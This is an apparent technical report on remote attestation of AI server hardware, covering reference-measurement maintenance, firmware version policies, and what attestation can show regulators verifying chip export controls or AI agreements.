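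Misreading the layout is more dangerous with the ConnectX-8. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, entry 18 gives the card's lowest acceptable firmware security versions only in layout 1.3.0. In layout 1.2.0 the entry is a reserved byte with the value 255, and in 1.1.0 it is a list of device identifiers. A program that checks only whether the first byte is at least 2 would accept the reserved 255 as a high version number. Checking that the entry is three bytes long would prevent this.

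The number of entries can change even when the layout stays the same. In layout 1.3.0, the card returns the reserved entries 19 to 49 over SPDM 1.1 but omits them over SPDM 1.2 and later. For the switch tray, NVIDIA warns verifiers not to assume a fixed structure, because an update to the root-of-trust firmware may renumber the measurements. The manifest that comes with each release is supposed to define what each measurement number refers to.

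For the ConnectX-7, NVIDIA's table of measurements conflicts with the CoRIM manifest. The table lists a 64-byte hash of the chip's security settings at entry 1 and marks it as absent from the manifest. The manifest that the IETF group examined, for firmware 28.39.4082, has a four-byte number at entry 1 that seems to mean layout 1.0.0. NVIDIA's separate description of the manifest also lists entry 1 as the layout version. If a programmer followed the table, the verifier would compare a 64-byte hash with a four-byte number, and every card would fail. The only safe way to resolve the conflict is to query a real card.

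Verifiers also have extra work to do because NVIDIA's CoRIM files follow draft 06, while the current version is draft 12. Draft 07 removed two outer markers from the file format, so the IETF group had to strip them from NVIDIA's file before processing it.

The file also identifies its subject only by vendor, NVIDIA, and doesn't name the ConnectX-7. Under CoRIM's matching rules, a detail the manifest omits doesn't restrict the match, so a general-purpose verifier could compare these values with evidence from any NVIDIA device. The hashes wouldn't agree, and the verifier might report that a good GPU contradicts its reference values. To avoid this, the verifier has to work out the product from the file's identifier, which requires code written for NVIDIA's files.

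GPUs need a different parser. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, all driver and VBIOS manifests for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use SWID, an older XML-based format. A verifier for a server with NVIDIA GPUs and network cards therefore has to support two formats from one company.

Manifests sometimes come out later than the measurements. In one version of the networking document, NVIDIA fully described the BlueField-3's measurements but listed the card's CoRIM files as "expected to be available". Until those files appeared, a verifier could authenticate the card's measurements but had no published values to compare them with. The files are now on the manifest service. NVIDIA also keeps revising the document, which it first released in August 2023. It had reached revision 5.0 by March 2026, and 6.0 followed.

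### What TPM reference values leave out

NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* explains that the values published with each release cover only registers that stay the same across machines and configurations, which is why the switch tray has values for only PCR0 and PCR7. Two trays with identical firmware can differ in things such as the disk's partition table and the host's settings, so no single published value would fit both.

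A TPM register combines several items into one hash, as the whole-platform measurement does on a larger scale. If one item varies between machines, a single reference value can't match them all, even if every other item is identical. The hash also depends on the order in which the firmware or kernel records the items, so five items that can load in any order could produce up to 5! = 120 final values from identical software.

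This happens with Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes programs and other files as the system loads them and records the results in PCR10. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which proposes a protocol for attesting programs that use Intel's SGX enclaves, notes that Linux doesn't necessarily load kernel modules in a fixed order. Two machines with the same software can therefore have different values in PCR10. The protocol avoids the problem by assuming a kernel with all its modules built in. Many operators of GPU servers couldn't use such a kernel, because NVIDIA's driver normally loads as a separate module.

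IMA also keeps a log of each item it measured. A verifier can recompute the hashes from the log, check that the result matches the register, and then judge each item separately. The order of measurement then no longer matters, but the verifier needs a reference value for every file in the log, and an ordinary operating system update can change hundreds of those values.

### Values that depend on the server maker

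A component's maker can publish hashes for its own firmware, but server makers often adapt what they buy. The ConnectX-8 returns two hashes of the server maker's configuration, one for the platform and one for the network functions. NVIDIA includes both in its CoRIM files, so it has to know the configuration in advance. If a server maker changed a setting afterwards, the card would fail to match the reference values even though its firmware was genuine, and the evidence wouldn't show which setting had changed.

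NVIDIA's template for a validated configuration, a form that records exactly what a confidential-computing deployment contains, assigns responsibility for each layer:

| Layer | What the template records | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Server platform | Server model, BIOS version, management controller firmware | Server maker or integrator |
| CPU | Model, protection mode, microcode, BIOS settings | Server maker or integrator, with the platform's security owner |
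| GPU | Model, count, firmware, confidential-computing mode | NVIDIA and the server maker or integrator |
| Protected virtual machine | Software versions and the hash of its disk image | Confidential-computing software provider and platform operator |
| Key release | Policy, reference values, source of certificate data | Software provider and whoever controls the keys |
| AI workload | Hash and signature of the program's image | Model provider and application owner |

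The server maker or integrator has to supply the facts about the BIOS, the management controller and the CPU's settings, and shares responsibility for supplying those about the GPU. The software provider and the key owner then have to load the CPU platform's measurements into the verifier. They also have to register the virtual machine's image before the verifier releases any production keys.

For the server platform, however, the template calls for a "validation report", which is meant for a person to read, while a verifier needs signed hashes. The expected BIOS version doesn't give the verifier the hash of that BIOS as modified by the server maker, so either the maker has to publish the hash or the operator has to measure a machine it already trusts. The template also suggests filling in several fields by running commands on the server, such as `nvidia-smi` for the GPU's firmware. That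 records what the machine has now, which may differ from what it should have.

The template's tests require a deployment to refuse to release keys if the virtual machine's image has changed or the certificate data has expired. The lifecycle tests cover an upgrade of the container software and a change of model key, but they don't include a new BIOS, management controller image or GPU firmware. The template also has no field for the firmware on network cards. An operator who wants to be sure that attestation will still work after a firmware update would have to add a test for it.

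### Reports of false alarms

Ordinary software updates have caused false alarms in attestation for years. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a verifier with a list of approved hashes can't distinguish a legitimate update from an attack, because both produce a hash that isn't on the list. Ruffin and colleagues (2025) studied Keylime, an open-source system that attests Linux machines using TPMs and IMA. According to *PRA-TLS*, they found that unexpected operating system updates caused false positives.

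In *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (2025), Red Hat engineers Sturmann and Peters list methods for handling system updates among the things remote attestation still needs to become feasible in practice.

NVIDIA's guides for the DGX B300 have the version numbers 26.07.1 and 26.08.1, which look like a year and a month. If so, the GPUs, network cards and NVSwitches all got new firmware within about a month. Two releases are too few to establish how regularly AI servers' firmware changes, and they don't show how quickly operators install the updates.

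Repairing a GPU can cause a false alarm in attestation. Some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs had faulty channels in their high-bandwidth memory. To avoid replacing the whole GPU, operators could use NVIDIA's diagnostics to permanently switch off a bad channel by programming fuses in the chip. The GPU then worked normally, but the repair changed measurements that attestation checks. NVIDIA warned that drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU can fail attestation with a measurement mismatch error.

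The advisory lists five affected drivers, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and recommends an upgrade. An operator who hadn't seen the advisory and followed NVIDIA's general troubleshooting advice would reset the GPU, reload the same driver, see the same failure and take a healthy GPU out of service. The upgrade itself requires another update, because the new driver has its own manifest, which the verifier must be able to fetch.

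The advisory doesn't give the number of repaired GPUs or failed attestations, and *PRA-TLS* gives no false-alarm rate for Keylime. So these cases show that legitimate changes cause failures, but not how often. The frequency would affect how seriously staff take each alarm. NVIDIA suggests that operators refer their security teams to the advisory to confirm that a failure came from the known hardware change, but the advisory shows only that a repair might explain the mismatch. To rule out tampering with that particular GPU, the security team would also need its repair record or a passing result after the driver upgrade.

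## What reduces the maintenance burden, and what does each method give up?

A verifier's owner can avoid much of the work of keeping hashes current by making the comparison less strict, but will usually know less about what each server runs. Other methods keep the exact hashes but deliver them sooner, or give the owner better reasons to trust them.

### A minimum version instead of a list of hashes

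Vendors raise a component's security version number when they fix a flaw, and Birkholz and colleagues rule out lowering it. A verifier can therefore store one minimum number per component and accept any release at or above it.

Suppose six component types each get four releases a year, and one release in four fixes a security flaw. An exact-hash policy needs 24 new entries a year, while a minimum-version policy needs only six changes. If a new hash arrives two days late, the verifier rejects good firmware for two days. A two-day delay in raising the minimum version doesn't stop any server from working, but the verifier accepts flawed firmware for two more days.

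A verifier that checks only the number can't determine which release a component runs. It also relies on the vendor to raise the number after every security fix, though the CoRIM draft says only that this "typically" happens. The vendor must also judge where to set the minimum, because an older release with a lower number may or may not be dangerous.

The security version number is also only as reliable as whatever reports it. Entry 10 of a ConnectX-8 network card's measurements gives the security version of its main firmware. If modified firmware could fill in that entry itself, it would report a high number. A minimum-version policy therefore works only if the card checks the vendor's signature on the firmware before running it.

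### The vendor's signature as the only test

The loosest policy accepts anything the vendor signed. The verifier usually infers that the firmware is signed by checking that the card is genuine, that this model refuses unsigned firmware and that nobody has used a debug token. PCR7 on the GB200 switch tray supports a similar inference about bootloaders. The owner has almost nothing to maintain until the vendor replaces its signing key, but the verifier can't tell this month's firmware from a three-year-old release with known flaws.

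Everything then depends on the device's check at boot. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe a review by their company, NCC Group. The reviewers injected faults into a device's main chip to get past that check, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. These attacks require physical access, which a server's operator has. An exact hash might still expose the modified firmware if the fault didn't also disturb the code that measures it.

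A second signature would make this policy safer. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, sets out the Open Compute Project's S.O.L.I.D. security requirements for data-centre devices, and prefers devices that check the customer's signature as well as the vendor's. Such a device wouldn't run a vendor's build the customer hadn't approved. But the customer would have to approve every release, which brings back some of the work.

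### One update under three policies

Suppose a ConnectX-8 card runs release A, which has a known flaw and security version 4. (The releases and numbers here are fictional.)

- On day 0, the vendor publishes release B, which fixes the flaw and has security version 5.
- On day 2, B's hash reaches the verifier. The owner adds it, deletes A's hash and raises the minimum to 5.
- On day 90, a researcher finds a new flaw in B.
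- On day 100, the vendor publishes release C, with security version 6. The owner updates the policies on day 102.

The vendor has also signed build X for one customer's tests. It has security version 5, and the vendor never published its hash.

| Day | Firmware on the card | Exact hash | Minimum version | Vendor signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, known flaw | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 1 | B, good but new | Reject | Accept | Accept |
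| 3 | A, known flaw | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 3 | X, signed but unpublished | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 91 | B, flaw just discovered | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 101 | C, good but new | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 103 | B, flaw known and fixed | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 103 | X, signed but unpublished | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Build X may be harmless, perhaps B with extra logging, but someone who briefly controlled the vendor's signing system could produce a malicious build with the same properties. Only the exact-hash policy rejects X from the start. The minimum-version policy rejects it on day 103, when the minimum rises above its version number, whether or not anyone has noticed the build.

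On day 91, all three policies accept B because nobody has changed them yet. An owner with a hash list can delete B's hash straight away and keep any other release that doesn't have the flaw. An owner with a minimum security version can only raise it to 6, which rejects every release at version 5, and the vendor hasn't published anything newer yet.

Flaws like B's are sometimes found after release. In February, AMD (2026) published a list of vulnerabilities that its own staff and outside auditors had found in its EPYC server processors. One flaw, which AMD rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity, could let a privileged attacker switch on an on-chip debug interface. No policy could have rejected the affected firmware for these flaws before they were known. AMD referred customers to their server makers for the BIOS update, so an owner who raised the minimum immediately would have rejected machines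 whose operators couldn't yet get the fix.

### A status for each version

With a conditional endorsement series, the vendor keeps the list of good and bad versions so that each verifier's owner doesn't have to. After day 100, the vendor in the example could publish:

```
For every ConnectX-8 card
  security version exactly 4     add "flaw 1: unacceptable"
  security version exactly 5     add "flaw 2: update soon"
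  security version 6 or higher   add "no known flaw"
```

The owner writes one rule, such as rejecting anything marked "unacceptable" and warning about anything marked "update soon". When someone finds another flaw, the vendor reissues the series and the rule stays the same.

All the conditions in a series have to use the same type of measurement. If they use security versions, as here, build X gets the same status as B. If they use hashes, X gets no status, but neither does a new release until the vendor adds a line for it. The owner then has to decide whether firmware with no status should pass.

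"No known flaw" can also become false while the firmware stays the same. Thaler and colleagues class the existence of known vulnerabilities as a dynamic claim, which needs proof of recency just as evidence does. They leave the method to individual protocols. A verifier with a series from day 80 would still report B as sound on day 91.

Intel runs a large system of this kind. When the protected parts of its CPUs need a security fix, Intel starts a process that its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* calls a TCB Recovery. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything the protection depends on. Intel publishes signed data that assigns each level of CPU firmware a status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate", so verifiers don't need a hash for every microcode release.

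They do need Intel to get the statuses right. After Intel changed its services one May, its newest data wrongly required some platforms to have a microcode update delivered in a new BIOS, when one loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel planned the correction for 8 August, so for almost three months an operator could have installed the right fix and still had servers that looked out of date.

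Intel's software has also had the opposite kind of fault. In November 2024, new status data exposed a bug in Intel's verification library that left two security advisories out of the results. According to Intel, a platform that should have had seven advisories might show only five. A policy that accepted out-of-date platforms unless one of the missing advisories applied would have let them through. In August 2026, Intel issued an advisory for the same library because the library could return too little detail for customers' security checks (Intel, 2026).

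Once Intel stops servicing a CPU, it no longer assesses it for vulnerabilities, and the CPU can't get a positive result under the newest data, however carefully its operator has maintained it. This is reasonable for security, but it means that an owner who follows these statuses strictly lets Intel decide when to retire the CPU.

### Grace periods

On day 2 of the example, the owner rejected every card that still ran A. If an operator has 10,000 servers and can update 500 a day, the rollout takes 20 days, and most of the fleet would fail verification in the meantime. A 30-day grace period would keep them all in service, but during that time the verifier can't distinguish a server that is still scheduled for the update from one whose operator doesn't intend to update it.

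For Intel's CPUs, Intel recommends a policy with three steps:

1. Check that the platform's status is acceptable.
2. Check that the date attached to its firmware level falls within the grace period.
3. Check which security advisories apply.

The third step lets an owner allow a month's grace for most flaws but none for a serious one, as long as the list of advisories is complete. Intel's verification library lets each relying party set its own grace period, or a different one for each protected program. The library also has an option to accept expired status data, for grace periods that outlast the data. An owner who uses this option may not learn about newer flaws.

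A grace period can also apply without the relying party knowing. According to Fortanix, a company that sells confidential-computing software, the valid editions of Intel's status data used to be at most six weeks apart. For the March 2024 recovery, Intel kept an outdated edition valid for up to six months after it disclosed the flaw, and for the November 2024 recovery it extended this to 12 months. A cloud operator could therefore delay a security update for a year, and the customer's verifier would detect no problem if it received the old edition. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

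Intel responded by letting verifiers request a particular edition of the data by its "evaluation data number". Previously they could request only "early" data, which reflects the latest recovery, or "standard" data, which lags by up to 12 months. In Intel's example, two recoveries occur within 12 months, so standard data still reflects the state before both, while early data requires the fixes from both. A customer who wants to require only the earlier fix can now request that edition by number and check that the verifier's signed data has the same number.

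A verifier can also set a minimum for this number. The blockchain project Oasis has code that treats status data below the minimum as invalid. This minimum-version rule for the reference data closes the gap that Fortanix described, if someone remembers to raise the minimum.

Faster updates would make shorter grace periods practical. Hummel requires that customers be able to update a CPU's microcode with only the CPU vendor's help, because involving the server maker adds delay and the server maker might go out of business.

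### Getting exact hashes to the verifier sooner

An owner who wants to keep exact hashes can get them sooner. NVIDIA already generates GPU manifests as part of the firmware build, and for the ConnectX-7 network card it puts the CoRIM files on the same download page as the firmware. An operator can download the firmware and manifest together and load the manifest into the verifier before updating any servers. If the operator had done this in the example, B would have passed under all three policies on day 1.

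More tools for this are becoming available. The US National Security Agency's *CoRIM* describes the agency's command-line tool for creating reference manifests. The IETF has published a draft profile that adapts the CoRIM format to Intel's SGX and TDX products and to Intel devices that use SPDM.

Issuing manifests automatically keeps the comparison just as precise, but it can remove a second check of the build. If an attacker slips code into the vendor's build system, the same system will hash the malicious firmware and put the hash in the manifest. The vendor could have someone outside the build team approve each manifest, though this would add some delay.

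An integrator can retire old manifests by signing a new list of active manifests that leaves them out, instead of asking every verifier's owner to delete them. The list has an expiry date, so a verifier that requires a list can't keep using an old one indefinitely. An integrator could also list only the manifests for one tested package of firmware. This would exclude many untested combinations, but servers in the middle of an update would fail verification unless the list covered both the old and new packages for a while.

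When a manifest is missing from the list, the verifier can't tell whether the integrator dropped that release because of a serious flaw or only because it had stopped testing it. The all-or-nothing rule also means that if one vendor's network card manifest isn't available, the verifier has to reject the whole list, including another vendor's GPU manifest that the owner urgently needs. Birkholz and colleagues let the owner set the policy for cases where several authorities issue lists at different times.

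### Public logs and reproducible builds

Build X passed two of the three policies because nobody outside the vendor had to know that it existed. A firmware transparency log addresses this by having the vendor add the hash of every release it signs to a public record that nobody can edit without detection.

The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, covers everything. To prove that B is in the log, the vendor supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root. The proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, so in a log of a million releases it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

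A verifier could then accept any firmware that the vendor has both signed and logged, so the owner wouldn't have to add each hash. X would fail unless the vendor logged it, and then anyone could see it and ask what it was for. But the log doesn't show that a release is safe. People have to watch it for suspicious entries, and they may notice one only after servers have run the firmware. The log's operator could also show different versions of the log to different customers, so verifiers or independent witnesses need to compare roots.

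Vendors have little obligation to run such a log. The S.O.L.I.D. requirements from January 2026 make signed firmware and rollback protection mandatory, but Hummel says only that a log of signed releases "would also be preferable".

A log shows that a hash is public, but not what code produced it. With a reproducible build, anyone who has the source code, the same compiler and the same settings can produce an identical file and hash it. Builders have to eliminate differences between runs, such as changes in timestamps or file order, and handle the vendor's signature separately because only the vendor can create it. They also have to know which part of the file the device measures. If an outsider's hash matches the vendor's reference value, the vendor's build didn't add malicious code that is missing from the outsider's build.

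Reproducible builds add work, since someone has to repeat the build for every release, but they let a verifier's owner rely on several independent builders and not only on the vendor. The main obstacle is that most outsiders don't have the source code for a GPU's firmware. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user asked for a way to reproduce the GPU's driver measurements without querying the GPU. The reply explains where the firmware files are, but not how to calculate the measurements from them.

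### Independent firmware review

Source code that builds correctly can still have flaws. In 2023 the Open Compute Project launched SAFE, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, in which approved companies review vendors' firmware. Kondziela and colleagues describe how a review works:

1. The reviewer checks the vendor's threat model, or writes one, using design documents, circuit diagrams and interviews with engineers.
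2. The reviewer examines the product within one of three scopes, each of which includes the ones before it. Scope 1 looks for flaws in a component, scope 2 adds the interactions between components, and scope 3 adds resistance to physical attack.
3. The vendor gets a detailed report, fixes what it chooses to fix and can ask for a retest.
4. If the vendor asks, the reviewer produces a short report for publication.

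According to IOActive (2026), one of the review companies, the detailed report stays confidential and the reviewer digitally signs the short one. A reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor provides too little information.

A verifier could use a review through a conditional endorsement that adds "reviewed under SAFE" when a component reports the reviewed firmware's hash. But a SAFE review has no pass or fail result, and the published report can list open problems. From the endorsement alone, the verifier would know that a review took place, but not whether the firmware is secure. Hummel requires a published report but leaves customers to decide case by case whether to accept the flaws it lists. The Open Compute Project also warns that if the quality of a reviewer's work varies, all of that reviewer's reports would come into question, and that conflicts of interest would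 reduce the reports' value.

The programme mainly saves customers from each commissioning their own audit. IOActive's *2025 OCP Global Summit* (2025) says that sharing audits between companies reduces costs, but gives no figure. The programme doesn't make updates easier, because the vendor has to send each new release back to the reviewer, who examines the changes. An owner who accepted only reviewed hashes would therefore wait for the review as well as the manifest, and might keep running flawed firmware while the reviewer examined the fix.

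Adoption of SAFE reviews is uneven. In an early review, NCC Group examined the firmware of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. In August 2025, AMI (2025), which supplies BIOS and management-controller firmware to server makers, described itself as the only independent firmware vendor with SAFE approval. Its two reviews covered the community editions of its products, so they don't directly apply to a server maker's modified version, which has a different hash. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes Keysight's review service, predicts that reviews will become more informative now that reviewers can check devices against S.O.L.I.D.'s requirements. If a device doesn't meet a requirement, the reviewer should record whether the device is secure anyway.

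### Exact hashes or version rules?

The best argument for exact hashes is that their failures are visible. The operator will complain if the verifier rejects a good release, but probably nobody will notice if it accepts build X. An exact list also lets the owner withdraw one bad release without affecting the others. And a vendor that publishes a hash commits to one particular file, which makes it harder to give one customer a different one.

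Defenders of version rules can reply that exact hashes require trusting the vendor too. If the firmware is closed, a matching hash shows that the card runs the file the vendor named, but not what that file does. An owner who doubts that the vendor numbers its releases honestly has little reason to trust its manifests. A list of exact hashes also delays security fixes and causes false alarms.

That reply is convincing if the worry is a dishonest vendor, since such a vendor could publish the hash of malicious firmware. It is weaker if the worry is a stolen signing key or a private build, because checking hashes against a published list can then catch firmware that a version check misses. Intel's errors also show that an honest vendor can publish wrong statuses. It's hard to say whether version rules are worse overall without measuring both these errors and the false alarms the rules prevented,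 and nobody has counted those false alarms.

The choice belongs to whoever relies on the result. In its security review of TDX 1.5, Google says that customers can delegate verification to a service but must take responsibility for that decision. Customers can also combine the two approaches. For example, a verifier could accept new firmware immediately if the vendor signed it and its security version is high enough, record its exact hash, and later reject the firmware if no published manifest contains that hash within seven days.

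Under this policy, B and C would pass on their first day, and X would pass for a week and then fail. The seven days have to start when the verifier first receives the hash from any server. If each server had its own clock, an operator could keep X in use by moving it to a different machine every week. A relying party that can't accept an unlisted hash for even one week could withhold its most sensitive keys until the hash appears in a manifest.

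## What would a passing verdict tell a regulator or inspector?

Confidential computing protects a cloud customer from the company that operates the server. That company usually wants the server to pass honestly, because a customer who discovers a false pass will take the work elsewhere. A regulator enforcing export controls, or an inspector checking a treaty, may face an operator with good reason to deceive. The operator owns the machine, can open it, runs the collector and decides when to install updates. It could, for example, schedule an update during a check and blame any mismatch on the update.

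One of Birkholz and colleagues' use cases allows for a hostile owner. In it, a manufacturer wants to hide its machine-learning model from the customers who buy its devices. The manufacturer can withhold the model until a device passes, but a regulator has no such leverage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention a substitute from nuclear non-proliferation, which is to presume that a party has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. The regulator would have to distinguish refusal from ordinary failure, because under a strict rule hundreds of servers in a large fleet could be failing at any moment even if their owner is honest.

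### What the proposals ask attestation to prove

NVIDIA has the scheme closest to use. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, which rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA says the software verifies the identity and location of its products for export compliance and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, could use the results in audits.

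According to NVIDIA, the operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent collects the GPU's evidence and sends it to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so an operator can see what the agent collects, but BIS can't tell from the published code whether the operator is running that version.

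The result covers individual GPUs, and only those on servers where the operator installed the agent. Attestation works for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not for the older Hopper GPUs, which the tool can only monitor. NVIDIA's attestation service has supported Hopper's H100 since 2023, so the limitation doesn't seem to come from the chip itself. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement starts, which GPUs it covers or what happens to operators that refuse.

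The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory checks for exports of advanced AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill, giving the last approval it needed.

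The Act might not require remote attestation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would also count periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" among the options, which seem to be assurances from a company rather than signed evidence from a device. The same article reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but that a congressman who cosponsored the Act says NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him privately it could meet them.

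Researchers ask for more specific proof. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls for a chip to prove its identity while a server at a known location times its reply. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers the protection of AI model weights, requires accelerators to prove to remote parties, without relying on the host, their identity and that their firmware is authorised. A composite verdict could come close to meeting that requirement.

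Other proposals go well beyond firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a developer proving to a regulator that a safety test ran and gave a certain result, that training didn't use a prohibited dataset, or that training stayed under a compute limit. Baker and colleagues want chips to certify which code and data produced a model, so that states can check each other's compliance with an agreement.

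### What a pass establishes, and what it leaves open

A passing composite verdict shows at most that the listed parts are genuine, that they reported firmware and settings the verifier accepts, and that they signed those reports within a short interval. Even this holds only if the roots of trust are sound, the reference values are trustworthy, and someone other than the operator supplied the parts list.

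| What a pass leaves open | Added measure | What the measure could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine is computing | Signed records of workloads; re-running samples; network and power sensors | Disguised models and data |
| Where the machine is | Timed replies to servers at known places; site visits | Short distances; machines in transit |
| What non-attesting parts do | Inspection against the integrator's parts list; seals and cameras | Changes inside a part that looks right |
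| Whether undeclared machines exist | Chip registry; random recalls; intelligence; whistleblowers | Chips that never entered the registry |
| What changed after the check | Unannounced repeat checks with short deadlines | Changes between checks; measurements stored since boot |

A site visit is the most direct way to examine parts that can't attest. An inspector could open a random sample of servers, compare the power supplies, cables and boards with the integrator's list, and seal the cases afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras to watch the chips between visits.

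### Checking where a machine is

Timing can show that a chip is close to a known server, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply takes time t, the chip is at most

d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply to a server in Singapore after 2 milliseconds would put the chip within 300 km, an area that includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

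The chip also needs time to sign, and every millisecond of uncertainty about that time adds 150 km of uncertainty about the chip's distance. The AMD server in Shang and colleagues' tests took 10 milliseconds to produce a CPU report. If the verifier couldn't subtract any of that time, the uncertainty would be 1,500 km, so ordinary attestation reports are poorly suited to this kind of timing. Avellar and Grunewald propose a firmware update that gives each chip a secret key and a narrow interface for answering timed requests. They estimate that development would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

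An operator can delay replies to make a chip's location vaguer, but delay can't make a distant chip seem near. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private fibre could make a distant chip seem near. This would work if the verifier assumed that signals took the slower, winding routes of the ordinary internet. A verifier that used only the speed-of-light limit would avoid the error, but could place the chip only within a much larger circle around each timing server. An attacker who controlled a timing server could falsify the measurements directly.

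Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of locating a chip by timing its replies at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That would often be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles from central Singapore. Timing also can't locate a chip while it is in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has to be running and connected to reply.

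Site visits can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

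A replica with no working chip can't sign a nonce. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest screening by serial number and then confirming with attestation from a powered-on chip. An operator could still try to connect the replica to a real GPU elsewhere, so the inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks before sending the nonce. The inspector can then confirm both the chip's identity, which a sticker can't prove, and its location, which attestation alone doesn't show.

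### Checking what a machine computes

Suppose each GPU in a cluster of 10,000 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, in

10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. A daily firmware check would return about 29 passes per GPU over that time, whatever the GPUs were computing.

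Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power and utilisation, which might show that the GPUs were busy. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. The GPU signs its measurements but not this data, so a dishonest operator might be able to alter the data on the host.

Attestation can identify a program if trusted code measures it at launch, which is possible in a protected virtual machine. The resulting hash helps an inspector only if someone has reviewed that program. Even a reviewed training program can produce a harmless model or a forbidden one, depending on the data and settings. Baker and colleagues therefore propose workload certificates, in which the chips sign a record of the code and data that produced each model. Developers have released a limited version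 as open-source software.

A signature shows that a certificate is authentic, but an operator could delete the certificate for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues suggest preventing this with permanent secure boot, which would stop a chip from ever running software that doesn't issue certificates. The software would still have to recognise models and data that the operator had deliberately obscured, and they list this as an open problem.

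Ansari rates workload attestation as needing research and development, mainly because existing protections didn't cover several GPUs at once. NVIDIA says its confidential computing now covers a whole 72-GPU rack, which makes this less of an obstacle. But the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs, and an inspector still can't tell from a rack's protection which model it is training.

The alternative is to check the operator's account from outside the chips. An inspector could re-run random segments of a declared training run on trusted hardware and see whether the results roughly match. Power sensors could then help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Over 30 days, 1,000 GPUs have 720,000 GPU-hours available. If the declared jobs needed only 540,000 but the sensors showed the GPUs busy throughout, a quarter of the computing would be unexplained. Baker and colleagues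 expect such estimates to be less precise than records from the chips themselves.

### Undeclared machines and later changes

Even perfect records from one data centre leave others unexamined. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips with added hardware for proving what they did. If these chips covered nearly all the significant work in a data centre, its operator could show that no large forbidden job had run there, but could still run one in a data centre without such chips. Nuclear inspectors met a similar problem in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald recount that heavy reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to the failure to detect a secret weapons programme there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each state.

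For chips, a registry would give inspectors a list to check. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a share p of the registered chips is missing, n requests find at least one missing chip with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 requests have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The number of requests needed depends on the share missing and barely on the size of the registry, so 300 requests would be a light burden across a million chips but a much heavier one for a single operator with 10,000. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which faults forced the replacement of about 0.45% of GPUs a year, which would be 45 a year for that operator.

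Recalls would also disrupt attestation, because a server with a missing or loaned GPU no longer matches its platform composition endorsement. The regulator would have to issue a temporary endorsement, or its own recall would make an honest operator's server fail attestation.

Checking at random times also helps catch later changes. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for asking only for "periodic" audits, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment first. Similarly, an operator who knows that attestation runs at noon could restart with approved firmware at 11:30. Suppose an operator runs unapproved firmware 10% of the time. Thirty checks at independent random times would catch this at least once with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, provided that a late or missing reply counts against the operator.

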